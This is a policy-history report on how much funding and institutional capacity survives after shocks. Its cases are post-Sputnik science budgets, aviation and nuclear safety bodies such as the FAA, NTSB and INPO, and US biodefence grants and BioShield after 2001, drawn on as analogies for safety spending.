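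The Vietnam War explains some of the early pressure. Defence spending rose from $48.8 billion in 1965 to $80.4 billion in 1968. In 1968 Congress also insisted on spending cuts in return for a tax surcharge, and the NSF's obligations fell 14% the next year. But defence outlays then levelled off, and their share of the budget fell from 44% in 1969 to 25.5% in 1975, while NASA's real outlays fell another 46%. The growth of social programmes fits the later decline better. The departments that now make up Health and Human Services spent 4.2% of the federal budget in 1966 and 10.2% in 1975, according to U.S. Government Printing Office tables. This is not evidence enough to conclude that Congress traded NASA's funding for social spending.

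Military money for universities also became harder to get. In 1969 Senator Mike Mansfield's amendment to the defence authorisation bill barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct and apparent link to a specific military function. Congress loosened the wording a year later, but officials stayed cautious about funding research with no obvious military use. The amendment came too late to have started the decline in federally funded R&D, which had already fallen from 1.86% to 1.50% of GDP by 1969, nearly half of its fall to 1975.

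### What was left in the mid-1970s

NASA, ARPA and the NSF all survived. NASA built four large centres from nothing in the 1960s. Goddard, Kennedy and the Houston centre now called Johnson are still in use. The Nixon administration closed the fourth, an electronics research centre, in 1970, and the Transportation Department took over the site.

NASA's own staff fared better than its contractors. The number of civil servants fell from about 36,000 in 1967 to 28,000 in 1971, while contractor employment fell by two thirds, from 376,700 in 1965 to 122,000 in 1971. Contracting had let NASA grow quickly without hiring permanent staff, and it also made the workforce easy to cut.

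University research also kept its gains. In constant dollars, American universities performed about four times as much R&D in 1975 as in 1957, and slightly more than at the end of the 1960s. The National Defense Education Act's loan program continued under other names until 2017.

Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973, after some of its members had publicly opposed his plans for a supersonic airliner and for missile defence. Congress gave the White House a science office again in 1976, this time by law. NASA never regained its Apollo-scale budgets. It received about 0.35% of federal spending in 2025, by The Planetary Society's estimate, compared with 4.4% in 1966.

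Yet NASA's budget, adjusted for inflation, has stayed above its 1961 level ever since. The White House's unsuccessful proposal for 2026 would have given the agency its smallest real budget since that year, according to The Planetary Society's *FY2026 NASA Historical Budget with Proposed Cut Context*. The NSF may be less secure. In *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, a report for Congress, Harris (2026) asks whether the agency can carry out its legal duties after cuts to its staff and funding.

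### Too many physicists

A government can cut a budget in a year, but training a physicist takes much longer, so students who finished doctorates in the late 1960s had typically started when budgets were still climbing. David Kaiser (2012), a historian of physics, compares student enrolments in this period to a speculative bubble. Enrolments fell as sharply as they had risen, rather than levelling off at a sustainable number.

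American universities awarded more than 1,500 physics doctorates in 1968. That year the placement service of the American Institute of Physics listed 253 jobs for 989 applicants, according to Physics Today. Two years later, at the April meeting of the American Physical Society, 1,010 people competed for 63 jobs, according to a history published by Optica, the optics society. Although the two counts may not be strictly comparable, they show that the job market worsened quickly, with the number of applicants per opening rising from about four to sixteen. These ratios are not unemployment rates, because many physicists found work through their professors or by writing to employers.

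The profession had expected a shortage of physicists, and a 1964 report had predicted a crisis by 1970. Optica quotes Kaiser's remark that the crisis arrived on schedule, but it was a shortage of jobs. In April 1970, Arnold Strassenburg wrote in *Supply and Demand for Physicists* that he saw no sign of rapid improvement. He also reported that industrial employers complained that new graduates were too specialised and looked down on applied research. A year later, in *On physics and employment of physicists in 1970*, H. William Koch was still asking why the crisis had come so abruptly.

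David Goodstein, a physicist at Caltech, estimates that an average professor trains about 15 doctoral students over a 30-year career, and that most of them want to become research professors. The number of research professorships would have to grow by about 9% a year to employ all 15. Total American R&D grew by about 8% a year in real terms from 1957 to 1964, so the system could seem sustainable for a while, but it grew by only 0.8% a year from 1964 to 1975.

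The physics job market could therefore collapse even though university research never did. A field that trains people for constant growth runs into trouble when funding merely levels off. The damage also reached people who had not yet chosen a career. According to Goodstein, the number of the best American students entering graduate school in science began to decline in about 1970. The American Physical Society responded with new employment committees and with fellowships in Congress and industry (Physics Today, 1980), but by then the largest classes had already graduated.

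### A race rather than a safety programme

Most of the money spent in response to Sputnik funded a race and had little to do with safety. Americans feared Soviet rockets, and their government responded by building better rockets, which advanced the technology that had frightened them. The closest counterpart to Apollo in AI is spending to build more capable systems, and a boom in that spending would not show whether safety research was growing.

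Some of the money went towards reducing danger. From 1959 ARPA ran Vela, a programme to detect nuclear explosions with satellites and seismometers, which helped governments check compliance with the test ban treaty of 1963. Vela also paid for much of the growth of American seismology, the profession that later pressed for earthquake safety. But it was a small part of the boom, so its success does not show that the rest of the spending was preventive.

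Rivalry with the Soviet Union probably helped NASA keep its funding in some ways and lose it in others. It gave NASA a goal that everyone could see, and contractors with an interest in its budget (California alone received 43% of the contract money from 1961 to 1968). Few prevention programmes have supporters like that, so they might keep even less of a boom than NASA did. But reaching the Moon first removed the main reason for an Apollo-sized budget, and a programme to prevent accidents or epidemics has no such endpoint. NASA's retention share of 0.33 is therefore a poor forecast for safety spending. The NSF's research grants and the physics job market are better guides, because neither depended on reaching the Moon.

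## Aviation and nuclear safety bodies created after accidents, 1956 to today

Aircraft and reactor accidents have led to the creation of organisations that work to prevent further accidents, whereas the money that followed Sputnik went mostly to a race with the Soviet Union. Several of these organisations have lasted for half a century. They are the strongest evidence that a boom in funding for prevention can become permanent, although some have kept their budgets while losing influence over the industry.

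### The Grand Canyon collision

On 30 June 1956 a TWA flight to Kansas City and a United flight to Chicago left Los Angeles three minutes apart. FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* reconstructs what happened next. The TWA crew asked to climb to 21,000 feet, but a controller refused because the United flight would be crossing at that height. The crew then got permission to fly 1,000 feet above the clouds, which that morning meant 21,000 feet. At about 10:13 a controller in Salt Lake City had reports that both aircraft were at that height and expected to cross the same line on the map at 10:31. The rules did not require him to warn them, because pilots in clear weather outside the controlled airways were responsible for seeing and avoiding each other. The aircraft collided over the Grand Canyon at about 10:31, killing all 128 people aboard.

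Experts had expected a collision like this one. The United States had eighty mid-air collisions from 1950 to 1955, though none between two large airliners. A technical committee had recommended modern navigation equipment in 1948, and Congress had accepted the plan. But appropriations for the Civil Aeronautics Administration, the Commerce Department agency that ran air traffic control, fell in the early 1950s, and the work slowed. Investigators listed inadequate facilities and too few air traffic staff among the possible causes of the collision.

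FAA's *Thunder From the Canyon*, an anniversary history, calls the crash the trigger for pressure that had been building since the end of the war. As Kingdon's theory would predict, work on a plan had already begun. In February 1956, four months before the collision, President Eisenhower had appointed Edward Curtis to study the airways, and in May 1957 Curtis proposed an independent aviation agency. Congress did not create one until after two collisions between military and civilian aircraft in the spring of 1958. The law review note *Air Law* credits those collisions with showing the need for unified control. Eisenhower asked for a law on 13 June, according to FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, and signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August.

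The act created the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA, renamed the Federal Aviation Administration in 1967). It put civil and military traffic under one system and gave the agency the power to write safety rules. The process took almost 26 months and three collisions, so the Grand Canyon crash alone might not have been enough.

### Investigators and confessions

A regulator that investigates accidents may have to find fault with its own rules. When Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967, it placed the board in the same department as the FAA. Five years later a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, but the pilots landed safely. The NTSB recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor, but the FAA settled for a voluntary arrangement with the manufacturer. In March 1974 the cargo door of another DC-10 failed near Paris, and 346 people died. At the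 end of that year Congress passed a law removing the board from the department.

The NTSB publishes the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations, but it cannot order anyone to follow them. The transport department must answer those addressed to it within 90 days, so any refusal is on record if the same kind of accident happens again.

People can learn the same lessons from near misses as from accidents, without the deaths, but only if someone reports them. In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and flew into a mountain near Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. According to a NASA newsletter (NASA, 2021), a United crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. United's pilots and the FAA heard about it, but there was no accepted way to warn other airlines quickly (NASA,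 2021).

The FAA announced a confidential reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had reason not to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power to punish them, to collect, anonymise and analyse the reports, according to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976. Under current rules, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

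By 1997 the system was receiving 32,000 reports a year, up from about 3,000 at first (*The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997)). It had processed half a million by its 25th anniversary in 2001, according to NASA's *ASRS*. These counts show that people were still using the programme long after most of them had forgotten Flight 514. They do not measure accidents avoided, and the increase does not mean that flying became more dangerous, since pilots may simply have come to trust the system.

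The Commercial Aviation Safety Team grew out of two crashes in 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 and TWA Flight 800, which killed 340 people. The following year a White House commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years, and regulators, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the team to work towards it. Its members study one type of accident at a time, such as pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground. They list possible remedies, estimate how much risk each would remove, and agree on who will carry out the best ones. The team reported that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

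That number may overstate the team's effect. The FAA measured its own version of the target from a baseline of 1994 to 1996, which included several bad crashes, so the rate would probably have improved without any action. Equipment that warns pilots of high ground also spread through the fleet in those years. The team had recommended it, but engineers had developed it before the team existed.

### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

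On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators made a similar mistake but recovered in time. No one had passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island, just as no one had told the crew of Flight 514 about United's near miss.

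The country already had an independent nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It had taken over regulation in 1975, after Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. After the accident, the NRC tightened its rules on operator training, control rooms and emergency planning. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate, and it said in its report that the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

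Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gives the fullest account of what followed, which it explains by the utilities' dependence on each other. Another meltdown anywhere would have threatened every utility that owned a reactor, so each had a stake in how the worst of them behaved. Industry officials told Rees that before the accident every utility had been an "island unto itself". Rees considers INPO a surprising success for self-regulation and attributes that success to the norms and peer pressure of a small community.

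The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, the government's inquiry into the 2010 spill, examined INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. According to the commission, an INPO evaluation takes five or six weeks and happens every two years. About a third of the roughly 20 team members are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are working staff from other utilities who join for that one inspection. The team spends two weeks reviewing data from the plant, then two weeks on site, where it watches crews handle simulated emergencies and examines maintenance, engineering and training. After another week or two of writing and review, INPO gives the utility a report and a grade from 1 (the best) to 5.

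The plant must reply with a plan for each problem, and the next team checks whether the plan worked. Once a year, INPO's president gathers all the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reads out the grade of every site. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain the grade there. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. When the oil spill inquiry reported in 2011, about 40% of sites had the top grade and 10% to 15% had a 3 or a 4.

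Insurance costs add to the pressure from embarrassment. The utilities insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they own together. It has access to INPO's assessments and charges less for plants with good grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and it might lose its cover. None had left by the time of the inquiry. INPO can also suspend a member, but INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) records that it had never needed to.

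### What happened at Peach Bottom

Documents about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the usual example of INPO's power, suggest that peer pressure alone worked rather badly. Operators there slept on duty, and top executives eventually lost their jobs. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a long letter to the board of the plant's utility, Philadelphia Electric. One of the utility's executives forwarded it to the NRC with a covering letter (Austin, 1988).

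Pate's chronology begins in December 1984, when an evaluation found that performance was declining. A year later INPO gave the plant a 5, and Pate told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". The reactors continued to run. In October 1986 INPO found some improvement and raised the grade to 4. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators were asleep on shift. The reports came from General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to make the operators more professional. The engineers had first tried telling management. Staff later told the utility's investigators about video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone in it was asleep.

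The regulator acted 27 months after INPO's first warning, on evidence INPO's evaluations had not uncovered. The oil spill inquiry gives INPO more credit, saying its concerns prompted the shutdown. In both accounts, INPO was influential afterwards. An industry panel found the utility's recovery plan seriously flawed, and Pate went over the chief executive's head to the directors and asked for his letter to go to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. By then the reactors were shut, so the utility needed INPO's good opinion much more than it had in 1985.

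INPO's secrecy can also keep safety warnings from the public. The institute keeps its reports confidential because it thinks utilities would be less candid if the public could read them. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But in about a dozen cases over two years, the NRC had not issued a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The report recommended that the NRC publish its notices even in such cases. The NRC had also cut one type of special inspection in 1982, from ten a year to between three and six, partly because INPO was doing similar work.

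### Chernobyl and the limits of international rules

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout two days later. Five months later, on 26 September, governments adopted two conventions. One requires countries to notify others of an accident that could send radiation across their borders, and the other sets out how countries can request and provide help.

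Treaties normally take years, but these were quick because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body founded in 1957, already had the Soviet Union and its rivals as members. The agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, and Chernobyl gave governments a reason to make similar rules binding. The conventions also required little money and left each country in charge of how it ran its reactors.

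The operators went further in one respect when they met in Moscow in 1989 and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which adopted INPO's method of sending working staff to inspect each other's plants. INPO hosts WANO's Atlanta centre, and a WANO review replaces one of INPO's own evaluations at each American station about every six years. WANO has weaker backing than INPO because its members work under dozens of different regulators and insurers. Tokyo Electric Power was a member when a tsunami overwhelmed its Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 and three reactors melted down. WANO then told its members to accept reviews at least every four years.

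Governments did less after Fukushima than after Chernobyl. The IAEA adopted a non-binding action plan. Switzerland proposed amending the main safety convention to require countries to bring older reactors closer to modern standards, but in 2015 the parties settled for a declaration without legal force.

### Who pays

| Body | Founded | Source of money |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | 1958 | Mostly taxes on tickets, freight and fuel, with some general tax money |
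| NTSB | 1967 | General tax money |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | 1976 | The FAA pays and NASA runs it |
| Commercial Aviation Safety Team | 1997 | Members contribute staff and carry out the remedies |
| NRC | 1975 | Mostly fees from licence holders and applicants |
| INPO | 1979 | Dues from utilities, according to their number of sites and reactors |
| IAEA | 1957 | Contributions from member governments |
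| WANO | 1989 | Dues from operators |

INPO is the clearest case of a funding boom that was not followed by a bust. Its budget rose 21%, from $81.6 million in 2007 to $99 million in 2010, while prices rose by about 5%. By then, no American reactor had melted down for three decades. The retention share is not very informative for INPO, because the institute did not exist before the shock and its budget was still growing 30 years later.

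The dues were also cheap for the utilities. In 2010 they were a little under $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum possible annual output, and by 2007 the median was above 91%. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, the difference is 0.28 × 8,760 hours × 1,000 megawatts, or about 2.5 million megawatt-hours a year, worth $98 million at an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour. If INPO was responsible for only a twentieth of the improvement, the dues paid for themselves about five times over. Many safety measures have no such commercial return, so INPO is a favorable example of an industry paying for safety.

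A 1990 law required the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, and the agency still recovers more than four fifths. The money goes to the Treasury, and Congress decides each year how much the agency may spend. Fee funding removes one reason to cut the agency's budget, since a cut saves taxpayers very little, but it gives the companies a reason to ask for cuts. Congress similarly controls the FAA's spending. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, air traffic controllers worked without pay and the FAA ordered airlines to cut flights, even though passengers were still paying the ticket taxes.

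### What the accident record can prove

The National Commission reported 14 or 15 major airline accidents a year in the 1950s and four or five a year by 1991. It estimated that the number of flights rose ten- to twentyfold over the same period, which means accidents per flight fell by about 97% or more. American airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025.

Assigning credit is much harder. Jet engines fail less often than the piston engines they replaced, and radar, simulators and collision warning systems arrived in the same decades. Manufacturers had their own reasons to improve, because only a fifth of Americans were willing to fly in the 1950s. The FAA required some of this equipment and helped pay for some, so technology and regulation overlap as explanations. The best evidence that a particular body improved safety comes from cases in which it recommended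 a remedy and a known type of accident became rare, as with flights into high ground.

The nuclear record improved on every measure that INPO reports. In the early 1980s a typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year, and by 2007 most had none. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had each fallen by a factor of seven. But these numbers measure how well the plants ran, and a plant can run smoothly for years with a dangerous fault. Plants also changed owners, and Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that deregulation and consolidation under fewer owners raised operating performance by about 10%.

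Meltdowns are too rare to settle the matter, though they provide some information. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years when Three Mile Island failed, and they have since run for more than 4,000 without another meltdown. Suppose that the yearly risk per reactor, r, never changed. The chance of at least one meltdown in the first 500 reactor-years and none in the next 4,000 is

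(1 − e^(−500r)) × e^(−4000r).

This is at most about 4%, when r is about 1 in 4,200. So the risk probably did fall, but the calculation doesn't show how much of any fall was due to INPO rather than the NRC, better equipment and new owners.

Averages can hide serious problems at a single plant. Davis-Besse, where a valve stuck in 1977, lost the main supply of cooling water to its steam generators in 1985. According to GAO, the NRC had recommended an extra pump six years earlier but had given the utility time to consider alternatives, and a special inspection in 1984 had looked at management controls and missed the weakness in the equipment. In 2002 workers found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Neither the NRC nor INPO had caught the corrosion. INPO called the discovery a defining moment and had every American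 plant study the case.

### How the checks weakened

The FAA has never had enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees approve much of the work on its behalf. In January 2011, seven months before Boeing launched the 737 MAX, the National Commission cited this as a good example of government and industry sharing experts.

The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful late in development, and the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know did not fully understand the change. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight, which crashed off Indonesia. The FAA then told pilots how to respond to the fault. Its analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but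 the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, as many as the DC-10 crash near Paris, before which the FAA had also trusted a manufacturer to deal with a known fault. Because both MAX crashes happened abroad, the safety record of American airlines still looked perfect.

In 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over the company employees who act on its behalf. The agency had stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in September 2025 it gave some of that authority back.

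The American record had also ended by then, when an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that helicopters and airliners had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other near the airport 85 times between October 2021 and December 2024. These incidents were on record, but the FAA had not moved the helicopter route. In July Congress voted a one-off $12.5 billion to modernise air traffic control, nearly seventy years after investigators of the Grand Canyon collision had complained of inadequate facilities.

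In nuclear power, the weakening is easier to trace through votes and orders. After Fukushima, the NRC required plants to buy portable pumps and generators, and the industry set up two national depots of spare equipment. NRC staff also drafted a rule requiring plants to protect this equipment against the floods and earthquakes that newer studies showed were possible. In January 2019, nearly eight years after the accident, the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement. The majority thought the NRC could deal with the new hazards plant by plant, while the two dissenters thought the commission had abandoned the main lesson of Fukushima.

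A larger change began in February 2025, when President Trump ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit important rules to the White House for review. In May he ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its radiation limits, cut staff and rewrite most of its regulations, with final versions due by November 2026. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners, without giving a cause. Several hundred of the agency's roughly 2,800 employees had left by early 2026. Meanwhile, the Energy Department was approving a group of experimental reactors under its own authority. It had shortened its safety requirements for them and shown the new versions to developers before the public saw them.

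The case for reform predates Trump. Applicants pay the NRC by the hour, so slow reviews are expensive, and a country that builds too few reactors may burn more coal and gas, which also kill people. In 2024 large majorities of both parties passed a law directing the agency to work faster and avoid limiting nuclear power unnecessarily. Critics of the 2025 orders object mainly that the White House now has more say over the regulator's rules while also aiming to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050. Congress had split up the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s to separate the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. Licence fees still paid for most of the NRC's work throughout these changes, but they did not protect commissioners from dismissal or keep experienced staff from leaving.

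## Anthrax, SARS and influenza, 2001 to 2013

In September and October 2001, soon after the 11 September attacks, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory. Airlines and power companies pay for much of their own safety oversight, but no industry pays for defences against epidemics and biological attacks. Nearly all the money spent on these defences after the letters therefore came from taxes.

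Some plans predated the anthrax letters of 2001. President Clinton reportedly read a novel about bioterrorism in 1998 and pushed for a stockpile of medicines and for pandemic influenza planning, according to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*. After the letters, these ideas quickly gained money and support. In January 2002 President Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism appropriation, and later that year Congress passed the Bioterrorism Act almost unanimously.

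Two grant programmes grew out of this legislation. Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) pays for laboratory testing, disease surveillance and emergency planning in 62 state, local and territorial health departments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs it and describes it as the only federal source of public health preparedness money for those departments (CDC, 2026). The Hospital Preparedness Program helps hospitals and emergency services plan together for a sudden rush of patients.

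Many of the country's roughly 2,000 public health laboratories used the first grants to upgrade their equipment, hire staff and begin identifying microbes by their genetic material, though *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of these laboratories, calls the surge in spending brief. North Carolina also set up seven regional teams in December 2001, each serving 7 to 17 local health departments (*Changes in public health preparedness services provided to local health departments*).

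### The grants from 2002 to 2026

The table shows funding for both programmes by fiscal year, in millions of dollars. PHEP figures up to 2014 are grants awarded, and later ones are appropriations, part of which CDC spends itself. The hospital figures cover the whole federal budget line for hospital readiness, including some smaller programmes. The adjusted columns correct for inflation using the GDP price index, and a tilde marks an approximate figure.

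| Year | PHEP | PHEP in 2002 prices | Hospitals | Hospitals in 2002 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 918 | 918 | ~135 | ~135 |
| 2003 | 970 | 951 | 515 | 505 |
| 2004 | 850 | 811 | ~515 | ~490 |
| 2005 | 963 | 891 | ~485 | ~450 |
| 2006 | 991 | 890 | ~475 | ~425 |
| 2007 | 897 | 785 | ~475 | ~415 |
| 2008 | ~705 | ~605 | ~425 | ~365 |
| 2009 | ~690 | ~590 | ~395 | ~335 |
| 2010 | ~700 | ~590 | ~425 | ~360 |
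| 2011 | ~615 | ~505 | ~385 | ~320 |
| 2012 | ~620 | ~500 | ~380 | ~310 |
| 2013 | 584 | 465 | ~360 | ~285 |
| 2014 | 612 | 478 | ~255 | ~200 |
| 2015 | ~645 | ~500 | 255 | 198 |
| 2016 | ~660 | ~505 | ~255 | ~195 |
| 2017 | ~660 | ~495 | 256 | 192 |
| 2018 | ~670 | ~490 | 265 | 194 |
| 2019 | ~675 | ~485 | 265 | 191 |
| 2020 | ~675 | ~480 | ~275 | ~195 |
| 2021 | ~695 | ~475 | 280 | 191 |
| 2022 | 715 | 455 | 296 | 188 |
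| 2023 | 735 | 452 | 305 | 187 |
| 2024 | 735 | 441 | 305 | 183 |
| 2025 | 735 | 429 | 305 | 178 |
| 2026 | 735 | 418 | 307 | 174 |

PHEP's totals look steady until 2006 only because later scares added money. CDC's state-by-state report, *Public Health Preparedness*, shows that they include a one-off $100 million for smallpox in 2003 and, for pandemic influenza, $100 million in 2005, $225 million in 2006 and $175 million in 2007. Without these supplements, funding for the program's original purpose fell from $918 million in 2002 to $722 million in 2007, a loss of 31% after inflation.

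CDC had given states about $67 million for bioterrorism preparedness in 2001, or roughly $70 million in 2002 prices. PHEP's retention share in 2026 is therefore (418 − 70) ÷ (951 − 70), or 0.40. The hospital programme started from a baseline of zero, so its share is 174 ÷ 505, or 0.35. Without the inflation adjustment, the shares would be 0.74 and 0.60.

PHEP's share may be overstated. GAO auditors found that the two programmes pass on nearly $900 million a year, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Report Finds Public Health Emergency Readiness Programs Lack Formal Coordination* (2026). Hospital grants account for $240 million of that, leaving about $660 million for health departments rather than $735 million. On that basis, the share falls to about 0.35.

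In 2019, just before COVID-19, PHEP funding was still about seven times its 2001 level in real terms. The anthrax letters did produce a ratchet, judged by spending before the next shock, although more than half of the gain had been lost. Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026) requests $1 billion a year, which would restore some of the lost funding. That would be worth about $570 million in 2002 prices, well below the first year's grants.

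Hospitals lost more, much of it in 2014, when their grants fell from $332 million to $228.5 million while PHEP grants rose slightly (Relias Media). A federal analysis cited by Trust for America's Health (2019) found that the cuts had slowed the hospital programme and left it unable to sustain earlier progress. Hospitals may have had less reason to fight the cuts. If the country's roughly 6,000 hospitals shared $240 million equally, each would get about $40,000, a trivial sum compared with what they earn from treating patients. PHEP, by contrast, pays all or part of the wages of nearly 6,000 people in health departments (Trust for America's Health, 2024).

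The White House's 2027 budget would end the hospital grants. The administration argues that states and PHEP could handle the work better, according to *Trump's 2027 budget* (Becker's ASC). Neither side has good evidence about results, because GAO also found that the health department does not adequately track whether states and localities can respond to an emergency.

### Jobs lost after 2008

Most health department employees depend on state and local tax revenue, which shrank in the recession that began in late 2007. Local health departments had about 16% fewer full-time-equivalent staff in 2019 than in 2008, according to surveys by their national association. Because the population had grown, staff per resident fell by about a fifth.

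Federal emergency money did not prevent this. Congress gave health departments about $1.4 billion for the 2009 influenza pandemic, on top of the grants in the table, but a department can't safely hire permanent staff with money that ends in a year or two. When the emergency money ran out, the base grants were also shrinking.

An agency can also lose staff while its funding holds steady. Congress kept CDC's budget roughly flat for 2026, but the agency's workforce had fallen by about 28% between late 2024 and May 2026 (Trust for America's Health, *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System*, 2026).

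### A guaranteed buyer

The government is practically the only customer for an anthrax vaccine, and manufacturers feared that the government would lose interest before they had a product to sell. In January 2003 President Bush proposed spending $6 billion on vaccines and treatments against chemical and biological weapons, according to *Chemical or Biological Terrorist Attacks*. Congress responded with Project BioShield, which set aside about $5.6 billion in advance for purchases over ten years. To end this funding early, a later Congress would have to take the money back rather than just fail to renew it, as it could with an ordinary programme.

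A purchase began when the Department of Homeland Security judged a germ, chemical or radiation source to be a serious threat to the country. The health department then chose a medicine or vaccine and could sign a contract up to eight years before it expected the product to be approved. The company received most of its money only when it delivered the product.

That last condition nearly caused the scheme to fail. In 2004 the government promised VaxGen, a small company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen had to finance the development itself, fell behind schedule, and missed a deadline to start a clinical trial. The government cancelled the contract in December 2006 and bought more of an older vaccine instead.

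In the same month Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies during the expensive stage between laboratory research and approval. This helped companies survive long enough to make the sale that BioShield guaranteed. Over the following years BioShield bought antitoxins for anthrax and botulism, a safer smallpox vaccine and a smallpox drug. Products supported by BARDA have won 109 approvals or clearances, according to ASPR (2026), the health department's preparedness agency, which includes BARDA. Some of these products might have reached the market without BARDA's help.

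Later Congresses moved more than a third of the advance fund to other uses, including BARDA. Since the ten years ended, BioShield has relied on yearly appropriations, which have held up well. The $850 million for 2026 in ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* is worth about $505 million in 2004 prices, compared with an average of $559 million a year in the original fund. BARDA has $1.05 billion for 2026, although the health department cancelled a group of BARDA's vaccine contracts in 2025.

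Funding for purchases lasted much better than the grants, probably in part because it goes to companies with contracts to defend. Those companies can also keep the government spending on an old danger. The New York Times reported in 2021 that anthrax vaccine had taken nearly half of the national stockpile's budget for most of the previous decade, while the stockpile ran short of masks. Purchases could lapse too. The government had bought more than 20 million doses of the safer smallpox vaccine, which also protects against mpox, but most had expired by the time mpox spread in 2022, when the stockpile held about 2,400 usable doses.

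### Research on a virus that disappeared

SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a new coronavirus, emerged in southern China in late 2002. It infected about 8,100 people in 29 countries and territories and killed 774 before health authorities stopped it in July 2003. Few scientists had worked on coronaviruses before SARS, because the known human ones caused little more than colds. PubMed, the American index of medical research, lists fewer than 300 coronavirus papers for 2002, well over 1,000 for 2004 and about 500 a year by 2010. By these rough counts, the field retained about a quarter of the increase before a related virus, MERS, appeared in 2012 and raised interest again.

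Vaccine development suffered more than basic research. American and Chinese teams each tested a SARS vaccine in a few dozen people or fewer, but nobody could test whether the vaccines worked because there were no more SARS cases. Peter Hotez, a vaccine scientist in Texas, told Congress in March 2020 that his group and its partners had designed a vaccine based on the part of the virus that attaches to human cells, and had manufactured a batch suitable for clinical trials by 2016. He said they found no one willing to pay for the trials, so they stored the vaccine in a freezer. CEPI, an international fund for vaccines of this kind, did not yet exist.

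Hotez argued that completed safety trials would have given the world a head start against COVID-19, though how large a one is uncertain. The SARS and COVID-19 viruses differ considerably in the part his vaccine targeted, so the frozen batch might have protected people poorly. The trials would still have shown whether the design was safe, and Hotez's group later used a similar design for a COVID-19 vaccine that India authorised in December 2021. The coronavirus research that was funded proved very useful. Government and university scientists studying MERS learned how to hold the virus's spike protein in the right shape, and several of the main COVID-19 vaccines used their method.

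### Binding rules without a budget

Governments had been discussing new international rules on epidemics since 1995, and SARS led them to finish the work. The old rules covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China did not break them when it concealed SARS for months. In May 2005 WHO member states adopted the revised International Health Regulations, which took effect in 2007 and bind 196 countries.

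The regulations require a government to tell the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event could become an international emergency. They also let the WHO act on reports from other sources, which makes concealment harder. Every country had to be able to detect, report and respond to outbreaks by June 2012. The regulations created no fund for this and asked countries only to help each other as far as they could. By their own assessments, about a fifth of countries met the deadline.

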